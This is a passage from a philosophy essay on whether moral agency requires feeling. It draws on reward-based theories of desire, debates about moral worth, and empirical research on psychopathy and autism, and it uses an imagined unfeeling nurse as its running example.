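Addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal artificially, so the desire for them can keep growing however little pleasure they bring. A reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that addicts then seem to want drugs far more than they want to do what is right. Yet most of us think slightly less badly of a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine than of one who does it to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that addicts act partly from habit, and that drugs inflate the reward they expect more than the strength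 of their desire. The reviewer doubts both claims. Being aware of a tic helps people stop it, but being aware of an addiction does little to weaken it. And if Pober is right that desires are states of expectation, the second reply fails.

The example shows that a drug can produce the signal that is supposed to constitute caring, in people who may wish they had never taken it. One could conclude that these people do care about the drug, or that caring takes something more, such as endorsing what one wants. The nurse would meet that condition if, on reflection, she still thought her patients' pain was worth preventing.

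The reviewer also questions whether all desires belong to the reward system. Rats bred without a working dopamine system starve unless someone feeds or stimulates them, but this might only show that animals need dopamine to act on their desires. Some human desires might come from judgements about what would be best, which might explain how people control themselves when they badly want something else. That would fit the nurse's case, since her concern for the man seems to have come from what she worked out about him.

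The reviewer's last worry is that Arpaly and Schroeder have revived a kind of egoism, because on their theory people act only for what rewards them. That doesn't seem to follow. If the man's relief drives the nurse's learning, his relief is what she wants. The learning signal is part of her wanting it, but she needn't want the signal or know it exists.

### Can something that feels nothing value anything?

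Véliz would say that all these theories leave out what matters. She argues that a being must feel in order to value anything, and must value things in order to act for moral reasons. On her view, a machine's values are only items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. If a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping, the ache in her arms is just the condition for carrying out an instruction, not a reason for the robot. Véliz quotes David Shoemaker's claim that, without any emotional investment, all of an agent's options would be on an equal footing. In her own account, imagining the pleasure or pain that their acts would cause moves people to act.

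The nurse, who ranks stopping above going on and then stops, doesn't see the options as equal. Véliz could reply that a ranking is just another list. But she would then have to explain what caring does beyond directing attention, learning and choices, or else hold that the feeling matters regardless of what it does.

Semler replies that if only feelings could move people to do right, something close to psychological egoism would be true. This is the view that everyone always acts for their own benefit or, in its hedonistic form, for their own pleasure. Most philosophers reject this view and think that people sometimes help others for the others' sake, regardless of how helping makes them feel. Semler adds that an agent without consciousness could want other people to be well off. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it wouldn't enjoy satisfying selfish desires.

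This is a good reply to someone who thinks we help others in order to feel good afterwards, but Véliz could adopt a better view. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* mentions the philosopher Moritz Schlick, who thought that people act because of the pleasure they take *now* in the thought of an outcome, which can be somebody else's happiness. A father who sits up with his daughter because he can't bear the thought of her being in pain isn't acting selfishly, but a feeling still moves him. To answer this view, Semler needs examples of people who act for others without any such feeling.

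The philosopher Dale Dorsey offers something close to that. He imagines Stan, a city lawyer who judges that it would be good for him to move to a small town near his family, but is so burnt out that he feels nothing about the idea. Dorsey says that Stan still values small-town life. Mogensen thinks the example fails because Stan would probably feel warmly about the idea if he weren't burnt out. If he visited the town when he was rested and was glum the whole time, we would start to doubt that this life was good for him.

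Plenty of nurses are burnt out in the way Stan is and still look after their patients well. If Mogensen is right about Stan, their example doesn't help the case for the nurse on the burns ward, since she has no hidden warmth. Perhaps she doesn't value her patients' comfort in the full sense that her colleagues do. But Mogensen also argues that an agent with no emotions, moods, pleasures or pains could judge some outcomes better than others and act on those judgements. That is enough to resist the second half of Véliz's argument, since the nurse might be unable to value in Véliz's sense and still stop because the man's pain counts against going on.

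### Credit for doing the right thing

Kant's tradesman, who charges fair prices because it pays, does the right thing but deserves no credit for it, so philosophers say his act lacks moral worth. Kant thought an act had moral worth only if the agent did it from duty, and many people take this to mean that the agent must do it because it is right. Nomy Arpaly disagrees, and her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn.

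In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck grew up among slave owners and believes he ought to turn Jim in. When he has the chance, he lies to the slave-catchers instead, and thinks he has done wrong. Arpaly thinks he deserves a good deal of credit, because he responds to what actually makes helping Jim right, even though he wouldn't describe it that way. He would deserve none if people deserved credit only for doing what they judge to be right.

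Arpaly and Schroeder suggest that Huck is moved by an intrinsic desire that everybody be treated with respect. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they would give him no credit if he only wanted never to betray a friend, since that desire could equally lead him to hide a friend who was planning a murder.

Julia Markovits defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). She argues that an act has moral worth if the agent's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that justify it, even if the agent would have acted badly in other circumstances. She imagines a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to save strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him. In her view, he still deserves credit for the rescue because he did it for the strangers' sake.

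Neither Arpaly nor Markovits makes feeling a condition of moral worth. If the nurse stops because she is hurting the man, she stops for the reason that makes stopping right, and both should give her credit. On Markovits's view, she would deserve it even if she would have hurried on had her own child been waiting alone at the school gate that morning. Neither gives credit to the nurse who stops out of prudence or the one who stops from habit.

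One possible motive for a person without feeling is a general wish to do right. Michael Smith thinks there would be something wrong with anyone who had only that motive. He noticed that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation usually changes too. A nurse who becomes convinced that newborns feel pain, for example, will start asking for pain relief for them. An internalist can say that the new judgement brings its own motivation. An externalist, according to Smith, has to say that she already wanted to do whatever was right and has learned that this includes relieving newborns' pain, so she cares about the babies only because caring for them is right. Smith calls this a fetish, because good people care directly about their children, their friends and fairness, not just as ways of being good.

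One of Semler's examples is open to this charge. An unconscious agent believes that it is right to help a stranger, wants to do what is right, and so helps. But Semler also describes an agent that simply wants others to be well off, and Smith should have no objection to that agent. A nurse without feeling could be like either of them. If the man's pain motivates her directly, she has no fetish about rightness, and she is less open to Smith's charge than a warm-hearted colleague who mainly wants to be a good person.

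Smith's charge may also be too harsh on people who want to act rightly, since they can also care about the people involved. Michael Stocker, in an example that Hildebrand discusses, imagines a friend who visits you in hospital and admits that he came only because it was the right thing to do, which would be hurtful. But Hildebrand points out that when someone is ill for months, affection can fade and visits can become a burden, and a sense of duty may then keep a friend coming.

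People who don't yet know what matters also need a general wish to do right. When the nurse was a student, she didn't recognize her patients' silence as a sign of pain. A direct concern about their pain would have helped her once she knew they were in pain, but the wish to treat them properly, whatever that involved, could have led her to go back and ask. The same wish might later lead her to take humiliation seriously before she saw for herself why it was bad. A general concern can also lead to a direct one, which need not keep depending on it.

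In *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020), Zoë Johnson King reverses Smith's charge. She argues that someone who responds to the features that make an act right, without caring whether it is right, does the right thing by accident. Suppose the ward sister has told the nurse to finish every dressing change within ten minutes, and the nurse believes that she ought to obey. She stops anyway because she is hurting the man, and afterwards thinks that she has let the ward down. Arpaly would give the nurse the same sort of credit that she gives Huck, but Johnson King would say that the nurse did the right thing by accident.

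## What do people with psychopathic traits recognise, and what do they learn from punishment?

Philosophers looking for a real case like the imaginary nurse on the burns ward usually turn to psychopathy, because people with strong psychopathic traits feel little guilt or sympathy but often understand very well what others are thinking. Many have also been punished for years. If they can tell which acts are wrong, recognising wrongness may take less feeling than Hume supposed. If punishment hasn't changed what they do, it would help to know whether they failed to learn from it or learned and didn't care.

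### Who the studies are about

Most prison researchers use Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised to measure psychopathy. An assessor interviews the person, reads his records and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, so scores run from 0 to 40. The items cover personality, such as superficial charm and lack of remorse, and conduct, such as impulsiveness and early behaviour problems. North American researchers usually treat 30 as the threshold for psychopathy, though some European studies set it lower.

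The checklist depends on detailed records, which prisons and secure hospitals keep. High scorers are also common there. Between 15% and 25% of prisoners in the United States reach the threshold, while Sinnott-Armstrong puts the figure for the general population below 1%. Kent Kiehl and Morris Hoffman have estimated that about 93% of adult male psychopaths in the United States are in prison or jail, or on parole or probation. That estimate may partly reflect where researchers have looked, since someone with equally little feeling who worked on a hospital ward would rarely be assessed.

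The total score is also a rough guide to how much someone feels. Only four of the checklist's 20 items measure emotional traits, and they account for at most eight of the 40 possible points. In principle, a man could score zero on all four and still reach 32. Few men will, because the traits tend to go together, but two men with the same total may differ a good deal in how much they feel.

Studies outside prison mostly rely on questionnaires. One widely used scale has 26 statements, including "For me, what's right is what I can get away with". Agreeing with that statement already expresses a moral view, so it isn't surprising if a person's score predicts their answers to other moral questions.

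### Blair's theory of conscience

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed an explanation of how children learn to hold back from hurting people. Some animals stop attacking when an opponent shows submission, and Blair suggested that people have a similar "violence inhibition mechanism". In his account, signs of distress, such as crying, set off an unpleasant reaction that interrupts whatever the person is doing. When a boy hits his sister and she cries, he has this reaction just after hitting her. After this has happened enough times, the thought of hitting her is enough to set it off.

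In the learning rule, r now includes the sister's crying. Suppose her crying counts as −1 for most boys. With a learning rate of 0.2, three hits bring the stored value of hitting to −0.488, just as three scoldings did. For a boy whom her crying hardly bothers, it might count as only −0.2. Three hits then bring his value to about −0.1, and further hits will never take it below −0.2. If hitting her also gets him a toy worth +0.3, he will learn to hit her.

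If Blair is right, ordinary conscience is partly conditioned, and people learn from a victim's distress as the boy learned from being scolded. On this theory, psychopathy would be primarily a failure of conditioning, and whether someone could make up for it by reasoning would be a further question.

In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris describes a 1997 study in which Blair and three colleagues looked for the weak reaction. They showed men pictures of crying faces, threats such as a coiled snake, and dull objects such as a rolling pin. They measured changes in how well the men's skin conducted electricity, which rises with sweating. Psychopathic men responded less than the others to the crying faces, but no differently to the threats and dull objects.

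Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, raises two objections to the broader version of the theory, on which negative emotions in general teach people what is bad. First, psychopaths seem to feel some fear, though less than other people. Second, negative emotions also lead people to do wrong, as when a child joins in bullying because he is afraid of becoming the next victim. The second objection has less force against the 1995 version, which concerns only a reaction to other people's distress. As for the first, the boy in the calculation has some reaction to his sister's crying, but the theory still predicts that he will learn much less from it.

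### Telling moral wrongs from broken rules

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, wrote that one of his patients seemed colour-blind to the moral side of life. The patient could repeat the right words but had no way of realising that he didn't understand them. Blair's theory made this idea testable by predicting that people who had never learned to recoil from others' distress would see little difference between hitting someone and breaking a rule about clothes.

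Blair gave the moral/conventional test to 20 patients in British secure hospitals, ten with high checklist scores and ten with low ones. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that the patients came under the legal category "Psychopathic Disorder", so even the comparison group was unusual. The high scorers tended to say that breaking a convention would be wrong even with permission, whereas Blair had expected them to say that harmful acts would be fine with permission. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why harmful acts were wrong.

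The high scorers had failed to separate the two kinds of act because they judged both to be wrong even if an authority allowed them. Their answers about moral transgressions were therefore correct, but don't show whether they recognised what set those acts apart. Blair suggested that these patients, who hoped for release, wanted to show how seriously they took rules. Neil Levy, in *Psychopaths and blame*, describes the usual explanation, that people who don't empathise with victims fail to see suffering as a reason that holds whatever an authority permits. That would explain why the high scorers seldom mentioned victims, but not why they thought that wearing the wrong clothes was wrong whatever anyone said.

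In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl used a test that gave prisoners no advantage for calling every act wrong. They told 109 prisoners that people would consider half of the acts on a list wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts. A prisoner who put every act in that group would misclassify half the list. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the men did, but IQ and scores on some groups of checklist items did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic individuals cannot know what is morally wrong.

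This study is much larger than Blair's, and it is good evidence that high scorers know where other people draw the line. It is weaker evidence of where they draw it themselves. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an online study of Americans that tried to separate the two by asking some participants whether *they* found acts in moral dilemmas acceptable and others whether *society* would. The review reports that high scorers seemed to differ somewhat in what they thought society would accept, and also in their own standards.

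Simpler ratings give mixed results. In *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy*, women in prison rated the seriousness of wrongdoing in pictures, and their ratings were unrelated to their checklist scores. But in *Distinct neuronal patterns of positive and negative moral processing in psychopathy* (2016), a study of 245 men in prison, high scorers were more likely to label wrong acts "not wrong". That study also included controversial matters such as euthanasia, on which people without psychopathic traits disagree too.

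*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports a set of experiments that found a more specific difference. Members of the general public with high psychopathy scores judged it more acceptable to frighten someone than others did, but judged physical harm much as others did. Véliz might expect this if people with psychopathic traits feel pain normally but have felt little fear, since they would have less experience to draw on when they imagine being threatened. However, high scorers also reported bullying and threatening others more, so they may have judged those acts leniently to excuse their own behaviour.

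### Sacrificing one to save five

Researchers have also given people with psychopathic traits dilemmas like the footbridge case. If people object to pushing a man because of an emotional reaction, those with weaker reactions should be more willing to push. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. The psychopathic offenders answered much like the other two groups, and all three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, for example by flipping a switch, than with their own hands.

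These men did seem to react less emotionally. After a stressful task, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in the two comparison groups but did not reliably rise in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that emotion is not necessary for judging moral dilemmas, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

The evidence is too weak to support such a strong conclusion. With 14 people in the main group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. On four of the dilemmas, the psychopathic offenders said yes more often than the others by 20 to 40 percentage points. Participants were also answering "Would you do it?", which isn't quite the same question as whether it would be wrong. A man whose cortisol doesn't rise during a stressful task may still feel a fair amount of emotion at the thought of killing someone.

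Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) pooled studies in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* to overcome the problem of small samples. Their main analysis covered 23 studies and 4,376 people. It combined dilemmas with tests of moral reasoning, in which people choose the considerations that matter most in a hard case, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was .14, so psychopathy scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. For moral reasoning alone, the correlation was .10 and might have been due to chance.

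Even .14 may be too high, because the published studies averaged .18 and the seven unpublished samples averaged .03, though the gap was not quite statistically significant. Results also varied across studies far more than chance would explain. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021) suggest one reason. They gave dilemmas to 60 offenders and found that different components of psychopathy predicted opposite decisions, so real effects could cancel out in a total score.

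The way moral deficits are defined is also a problem. Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual answer. By that standard, a kind philosopher who thinks we should always save the greater number would look morally impaired. Someone may agree to push one man to his death because he cares a great deal about the five people it would save, or because he doesn't much mind killing the one.

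More recent studies try to tell these two people apart. They vary whether the act would do more good than harm, and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. Someone who cares about the greater good will respond to the first change, and someone who cares about norms will respond to the second. Several such studies, including *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people, have linked higher psychopathy scores with less sensitivity to moral norms. These effects appear mainly in questionnaire studies of the general public, and it isn't clear how far they apply to men in prison.

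The most relevant figure for the nurse's case comes from a smaller analysis by Marshall and colleagues of what people say matters to them when they decide whether something is wrong. High scorers gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −.26), but also to fairness, purity and authority, and Marshall and colleagues could not show that the reduction was greater for harm than for the others. So high scorers mostly sort acts as other people do, but say that harm matters less to them. This is closer to the case of the boy who knows that his sister will be hurt and rates her pain at −2 instead of −10.

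An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits show a broader range of unusual moral reasoning than adults do. They may grow out of it or get better at giving the answers people want to hear. But in the two teenage samples that Marshall and colleagues included, the correlation was in the opposite direction.

### Reactions too quick to fake

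Since psychopathic people often lie, Sinnott-Armstrong puts little trust in what they say about right and wrong. He and his collaborators borrowed a method from research on implicit racial bias, where people who sincerely support equality may still react differently to faces of different races. They wanted to measure a person's reaction to a wrong before he had time to compose one.

*Implicit moral evaluations* (Cameron, Payne and colleagues, 2016) describes the task, in which two words flash up in quick succession and participants have to ignore the first and say whether the second names something morally wrong. If "murder" comes just before "baking", some people mistakenly answer "wrong" because their reaction to murder carries over. In the first experiment, participants had less than a second to answer. The researchers used the pattern of mistakes to estimate separately how strongly each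 person reacted to the first word and how well they could judge the second.

Sinnott-Armstrong reports that men in prison with low psychopathy scores reacted to moral wrongs as expected. In men with high scores, this reaction was much weaker or absent, though they reacted normally to other unpleasant words. He concludes that the men with high scores can state moral rules without appreciating them. But he gives no sample size or effect size, and the prison results do not seem to have appeared in a published paper, so other researchers can't yet check them.

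Across four experiments with 235 participants, Cameron and colleagues found that people with higher scores on a psychopathy questionnaire had weaker quick reactions to words for wrongs. The correlation was small (−.20, or about 4% of the variation). Scores were not reliably linked to reactions to other unpleasant words, or to how accurately people judged the words they were asked to judge. An older study, *They know the words, but not the music* (Blair, Richell and colleagues, 2006), had a similar result. A word's meaning sped up psychopathic offenders' responses to a related word as much as it did other people's, but its pleasantness or unpleasantness affected their responses less.

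Other implicit measures have done badly with this population. *In the I of the beholder*, published in 2024, tested whether quick associations could reveal how psychopathic people see themselves. The results differed across three studies, and people's scores varied too much between sessions to be useful in the clinic. A large effect in one prison sample therefore needs replicating before anyone bases a legal argument on it.

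Even if the finding holds up, it would not show that high scorers fail to recognise moral reasons. The nurse on the burns ward would presumably fail this test too, since she has to work out that something is wrong and the task leaves her no time. A quick reaction also doesn't show that someone recognises a moral reason, because it may come from whatever they grew up hearing people condemn. In a fifth experiment, Cameron and colleagues tested people who had voted in a referendum on same-sex marriage. Those who voted to ban same-sex marriage tended to react to it as they did to wrongs, although there were few participants and the difference between the two groups of voters was not quite reliable.

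### Learning from losses

A person with psychopathic traits might know what is wrong and still be bad at learning from punishment. Psychologists study this kind of learning with passive avoidance tasks, in which people have to learn when to hold back.

In 1986 Joseph Newman and David Kosson showed prisoners a series of two-digit numbers. The men had to learn by trial and error which numbers to press a button for. In one version, they won money by pressing for a good number and lost money by pressing for a bad one. Men with high psychopathy scores pressed for bad numbers more often than men with low scores did. In the other version, the men could only lose money, either by pressing for a bad number or by failing to press for a good one. The high scorers did as well as everyone else in this version.

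So people with psychopathic traits could learn from losses, but less well when they could also gain something. Newman's explanation was that once they are pursuing something, they pay less attention to what is around it, including signs that they should stop. In terms of the learning rule, a loss they barely notice can produce only a small prediction error.

Newman, Kosson and Mark Patterson found support for this a year later with a computerised card game. The chance of losing rose steadily, so it eventually made sense to quit. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores kept playing too long and lost more money. But when the experimenters made everyone wait five seconds after each card, with a record of recent results on the screen, these prisoners quit about as early as the others. If they hadn't cared about losing, the pause should not have helped.

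Attention may also affect fear. In a 2010 experiment by Newman and colleagues, prisoners saw letters in different colours, and one colour warned of a possible electric shock. The researchers measured how strongly the men blinked at a sudden noise, since frightened people blink harder. High scorers showed normal fear when they had to report the colour, but when they had to report whether the letter was a capital, their fear was weaker than other prisoners'. *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy* (Yoder, Harenski and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 88 men in prison who were shown short scenes of people harming or helping each other. When the men weren't asked to judge the morality of the scenes, high scorers showed less activity in some brain regions in response to harm, as compared with help.

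Later studies also point to a learning problem, but less clearly than the first. When Newman and William Schmitt repeated the numbers task in 1998, they found the deficit in white prisoners with low anxiety but little sign of it in Black prisoners. In 2004 Blair and colleagues varied how much each number was worth. Psychopathic men adjusted their choices to the size of a reward but not of a punishment, which looks more like a weak response to punishment than a failure to notice it.

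In 2015, Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld pooled 94 samples with 7,340 participants and found a correlation of .20 between psychopathy and the attention problems that Newman's theory predicts. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. A year later, Sylco Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues separated automatic responses to threat from the conscious experience of fear. Psychopathy correlated at .21 with weaker automatic responses but only at about .10 with less conscious fear, and the second correlation might have been due to chance. This is a reason to doubt that psychopaths have no feelings, since they may well feel fear much as others do once they have noticed a threat.

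The nurse would be a poor learner if she had Newman's problem. If a supervisor called out "you're hurting him" while she was hurrying to finish before her break, it might have no effect on her. But the supervisor could stop her, wait, and make her look at the man's hand. That would deal with inattention, but it would not help if she noticed the hand, understood what it meant and didn't mind.

### Rewarding violent boys

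Many clinicians long thought treatment was pointless for people with psychopathic traits. Michael Caldwell and his colleagues tried it with some of the most violent boys in Wisconsin's juvenile prisons, at a secure unit called the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center. Caldwell's team thought ordinary prisons had made these boys worse, because a boy who defied the staff was punished more harshly, which made him more defiant. At Mendota, staff rated each boy's behaviour throughout the day, and a good day earned him privileges the next day. He also got far more therapy than he would have elsewhere.

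In 2006 Caldwell and three colleagues compared 56 boys from the unit with 85 who had stayed in ordinary juvenile prisons. All had high scores on the youth version of Hare's checklist. In the two years after release, the treated boys were slower to commit new violent offences. The boys had not gone to the unit at random, so the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but they may have missed some. According to the Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*, an unusual pattern of brain activity need not prevent successful treatment.

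While a boy was in the unit, prudential compliance would explain his behaviour well, because not hitting anyone today could earn him a video game tomorrow. Conditioning would explain it too, because staff rewarded calm behaviour every day. After he left, nobody gave him points. If he had stayed calm only to earn privileges, he should have started hitting people again fairly soon. The treated boys did better for two years, which counts against the simplest version of the prudential explanation.

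The study's result doesn't count against a broader explanation based on prudence. After release, a boy still has prudent reasons to avoid violence, because he could go back to prison, and the unit may have taught him to think further ahead. He might also have acquired calmer habits that didn't have time to fade. Or, during months when adults treated him decently and nobody threatened him, he may have begun to care what happened to other people. The study measured new offences, which matter most to potential victims, but all of these explanations predict fewer of them. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the boys did when they could hurt someone and get away with it, and crime records are especially bad at showing that.

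The results still undermine the claim that people with psychopathic traits cannot learn to behave better. They also fit what Newman found, since boys who pay little attention to punishment while pursuing a reward may learn more easily when good behaviour earns the reward.

### How much is missing?

Several critics think philosophers have too readily accepted that psychopaths are morally blind. In a 2020 review, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths found no consistent, well-replicated evidence that psychopathic people have a deficit in moral judgement. Jalava and Griffiths had earlier criticised philosophers for relying too heavily on Blair's work. Sackris lists philosophers who treat psychopaths as incapable of ordinary moral judgement, and points out that the brain research is also inconsistent. One pooled analysis found reduced activity in the amygdala, a region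 involved in fear and other emotions, but a later analysis that shared 16 of its studies did not.

The critics are right to reject the strong claim that people with psychopathic traits are blind to morality. Prisoners with these traits sort wrongs as accurately as other prisoners, and the traits account for 2% of the variation in answers to moral dilemmas. But newer studies of sensitivity to norms, and the lower weight that high scorers give to harm, suggest a real but milder difference.

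Sackris also has an argument that doesn't depend on the data. He thinks people use one general capacity for judgement on all questions, including moral ones. If no part of the brain is devoted to moral judgement, it makes little sense to say that someone has lost only that. However, a person can have trouble with one kind of thing without having a separate faculty for it. People did not evolve a part of the brain for reading, yet some children who do well at other things have great trouble learning to read. Blair's theory is roughly that a boy who reacts weakly to other people's distress could learn most things normally but learn badly about harm, and this doesn't require a moral faculty either.

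Others defend the old view by changing what counts as a moral judgement. Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, argues that when psychopathic people call something wrong, they are often only using their knowledge of local norms for their own purposes, so we should infer what they really judge mainly from how they usually behave. This is sensible advice about a practised liar, but it is too harsh as a general rule, since a man who drinks too much and then shouts at his children may sincerely think every morning that he was wrong. The rule is also circular in the same way as the internalists' refusal to count judgements that don't motivate.

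Larsen offers a better interpretation of the evidence. If psychopaths have less emotion than other people, rather than none, we should expect only small differences in their moral judgement, and the pooled studies show small differences. Researchers had assumed that psychopaths had no emotions and predicted that they would be unable to make moral judgements. When that prediction failed, they concluded that emotion didn't matter. Someone who thinks that feeling is necessary for moral judgement can accept all of this, because a little feeling may be enough, or a person may need it only in childhood, while learning which acts hurt people.

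If people can learn about right and wrong without much help from feeling, that would explain the same small differences equally well. High scorers may simply remember what parents, teachers, priests and judges have told them is wrong. So the results do not support Cima's conclusion more than Larsen's.

Psychopathy also comes with other problems. In Cima's study, 64% of the psychopathic offenders had been diagnosed with substance abuse, compared with 39% of the other offenders, and all the psychopathic offenders had a personality disorder. The few whose IQ was on record averaged 82, against 93 for the other offenders, although with so few men that gap could be chance. When a man like this hurts someone, he may have done so because he felt nothing for the victim, or because he was drunk, acted on impulse or was too intent on taking the victim's wallet to notice his face. The nurse has none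 of these other problems. We would learn most about her from people who have never felt much for anyone but who pay attention, plan ahead and have stayed out of trouble, and researchers using a checklist that relies on prison files will seldom find them.

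## What do autism and frontal brain injury show about the need for feeling?

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared autistic people with psychopaths. Psychologists commonly said that autistic people lacked empathy, as psychopaths do, yet many autistic people care a great deal about doing the right thing. If a lack of empathy explained why psychopaths treat people badly, we would expect autistic people to do the same. Since they don't, Kennett concluded that psychopaths must be missing something else, which she called "reverence for reason" and identified with Kant's motive of duty.

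By empathy, Kennett meant imagining oneself in another person's position and so feeling some of their emotion. Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, quotes her claim that autistic people can come to see other people's interests as reasons, as they do their own, even if they struggle to tell what those interests are. If Kennett is right, the nurse on the burns ward could be a moral agent without ever sharing a patient's distress.

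### Grandin's library and Sinclair's code

Kennett relied partly on what autistic people had said about themselves. Temple Grandin, an expert on livestock, told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she had stored years of memories of how people behaved, like a library of videotapes. She replayed them until she could predict what someone would do in similar circumstances. The method sometimes failed. When Sacks first met her, tired and thirsty after a long journey, Grandin didn't notice and offered him nothing to drink.

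Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, described having to develop a separate "translation code" for each person. Sinclair once met someone who was sobbing with grief and couldn't answer questions about what would help. Sinclair could see the person was upset and worked out that doing something would be better than nothing, but didn't know what to do. The person needed to be held or touched, which Sinclair had never realised about anyone before. Kennett thinks Sinclair acted from a concern to do the right thing, whatever that was.

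Grandin and Sinclair learned to read other people much as the nurse did, from experience and by explicit reasoning. But Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, points out that Sinclair could have had at least three motives. Sinclair might have wanted to do what was right, to fit in by doing what people usually do when someone cries, or to comfort the person because the tears upset Sinclair. Only the first is Kant's motive of duty. Arpaly would presumably give credit for the third as well, but with that motive Sinclair would be an example of sympathy without much skill, nearly the reverse of the nurse. We can infer even less about Grandin's motives from her library, since she may have built it mainly to make other people less bewildering.

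### Following rules without seeing their point

Victoria McGeer accepts that many autistic people care about moral rules but doubts that this shows a Kantian respect for morality. The social world can be confusing and even painful for them, and rules make it more predictable. An autistic person might therefore follow the rules she was taught, and want everyone else to follow them, without understanding what they are for. David Shoemaker has since repeated this doubt in his work on responsibility.

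According to Driver, McGeer suggests that a strong desire for order can support moral agency, and that morality draws on several kinds of concern, including compassion and concern about one's place in society and in the cosmos. McGeer does not think that autistic people are moved by reason alone. On this view, moral agency needs some emotion, but not necessarily empathy.

Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith, in *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, asked whether autism really challenges Hume. Driver sets out their version of the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

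1. Empathy is the only source of morality.
2. People without empathy should therefore have no morality.
3. Autistic people lack empathy.
4. Autistic people have a sense of morality.

Kennett rejects the first claim. Michael Slote, who makes empathy central to morality, rejects the third or the fourth, depending on the person. He says some autistic people do have empathy, and the people in Kennett's examples seem mostly to want to fit in or please others. Driver thinks Hume's followers have a better reply, because caring about people doesn't require catching their emotions. A doctor who sorts casualties after a disaster has to suppress his sympathy to work, but he may care about the casualties as much as ever. Driver thinks a moral agent has to care about doing right and be able to reflect on that caring and correct it. She still thinks moral commitment rests on desire. If desires need not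 be felt, as Arpaly and Schroeder hold, the nurse could count as a moral agent on her version of Hume's view.

Experiments can help test McGeer's doubt. A person who follows rules without seeing their point should have trouble telling moral rules from other rules. In 1996 James Blair gave autistic children the moral/conventional test, and they distinguished moral rules from conventional ones, even those children who failed tests of understanding other people's false beliefs.

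Ten years later, Alan Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia added stories about "cry babies", children who cry without good reason, for example because another child has eaten her own biscuit. Autistic children condemned acts that really wronged someone but did not condemn a child for making a cry baby cry. Non-autistic preschoolers did the same. A child who had only learned a rule against making people cry, or who only recoiled from crying, should have condemned the act in both cases.

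Other findings fit McGeer's suggestion better. Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, note that autistic people tend to cite rules to explain how moral wrongs differ from conventional ones, whereas other people usually mention the victim's suffering. Autistic people also tend to judge accidental harms more harshly. Felletti, in *What Autism Can Tell Us*, discusses a study by Joseph Moran and colleagues in which autistic adults, unlike others, judged accidental and attempted harms alike. Suppose one woman poisons a friend's coffee because she thinks the powder is sugar, and another gives her friend sugar because she thinks it is poison. Most people blame the second woman much more. Someone who judged the two equally might be applying a rule about outcomes, but Patil and colleagues suggest that autistic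 people react strongly to the victim's suffering and have trouble weighing the agent's innocent intention against it. If so, these judgements come partly from feeling.

Autistic people's choices in private are better evidence against Slote's suggestion that they only want to fit in. In 2011 Keise Izuma and colleagues asked people to choose whether to give money to charity, sometimes with an observer present. Non-autistic participants gave more when someone was watching, but autistic participants did not. In 2021 Yang Hu and colleagues offered people money on condition that a morally bad cause would benefit too. Participants made some choices in public and some in private. Autistic participants were much more likely to refuse. The researchers suggested that they were applying a rule against serving a bad cause, so McGeer could still ask whether they saw the point of the rule. But a desire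 to please others would not explain the refusals well.

A general love of order doesn't explain everything either. Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) found that autistic participants supported "binding" values, which include loyalty, respect for authority and purity, less than other participants did. We might expect someone who mainly wanted a stable set of rules to value authority more.

### Is affective empathy missing in autism?

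Bollard's main objection is that Kennett misread the evidence on empathy. Kennett assumed that people have to imagine another person's state of mind before they can share the emotion, so anyone who had trouble imagining the state of mind would also have trouble sharing the emotion. But many autistic people who find it hard to work out what others feel respond strongly once they know.

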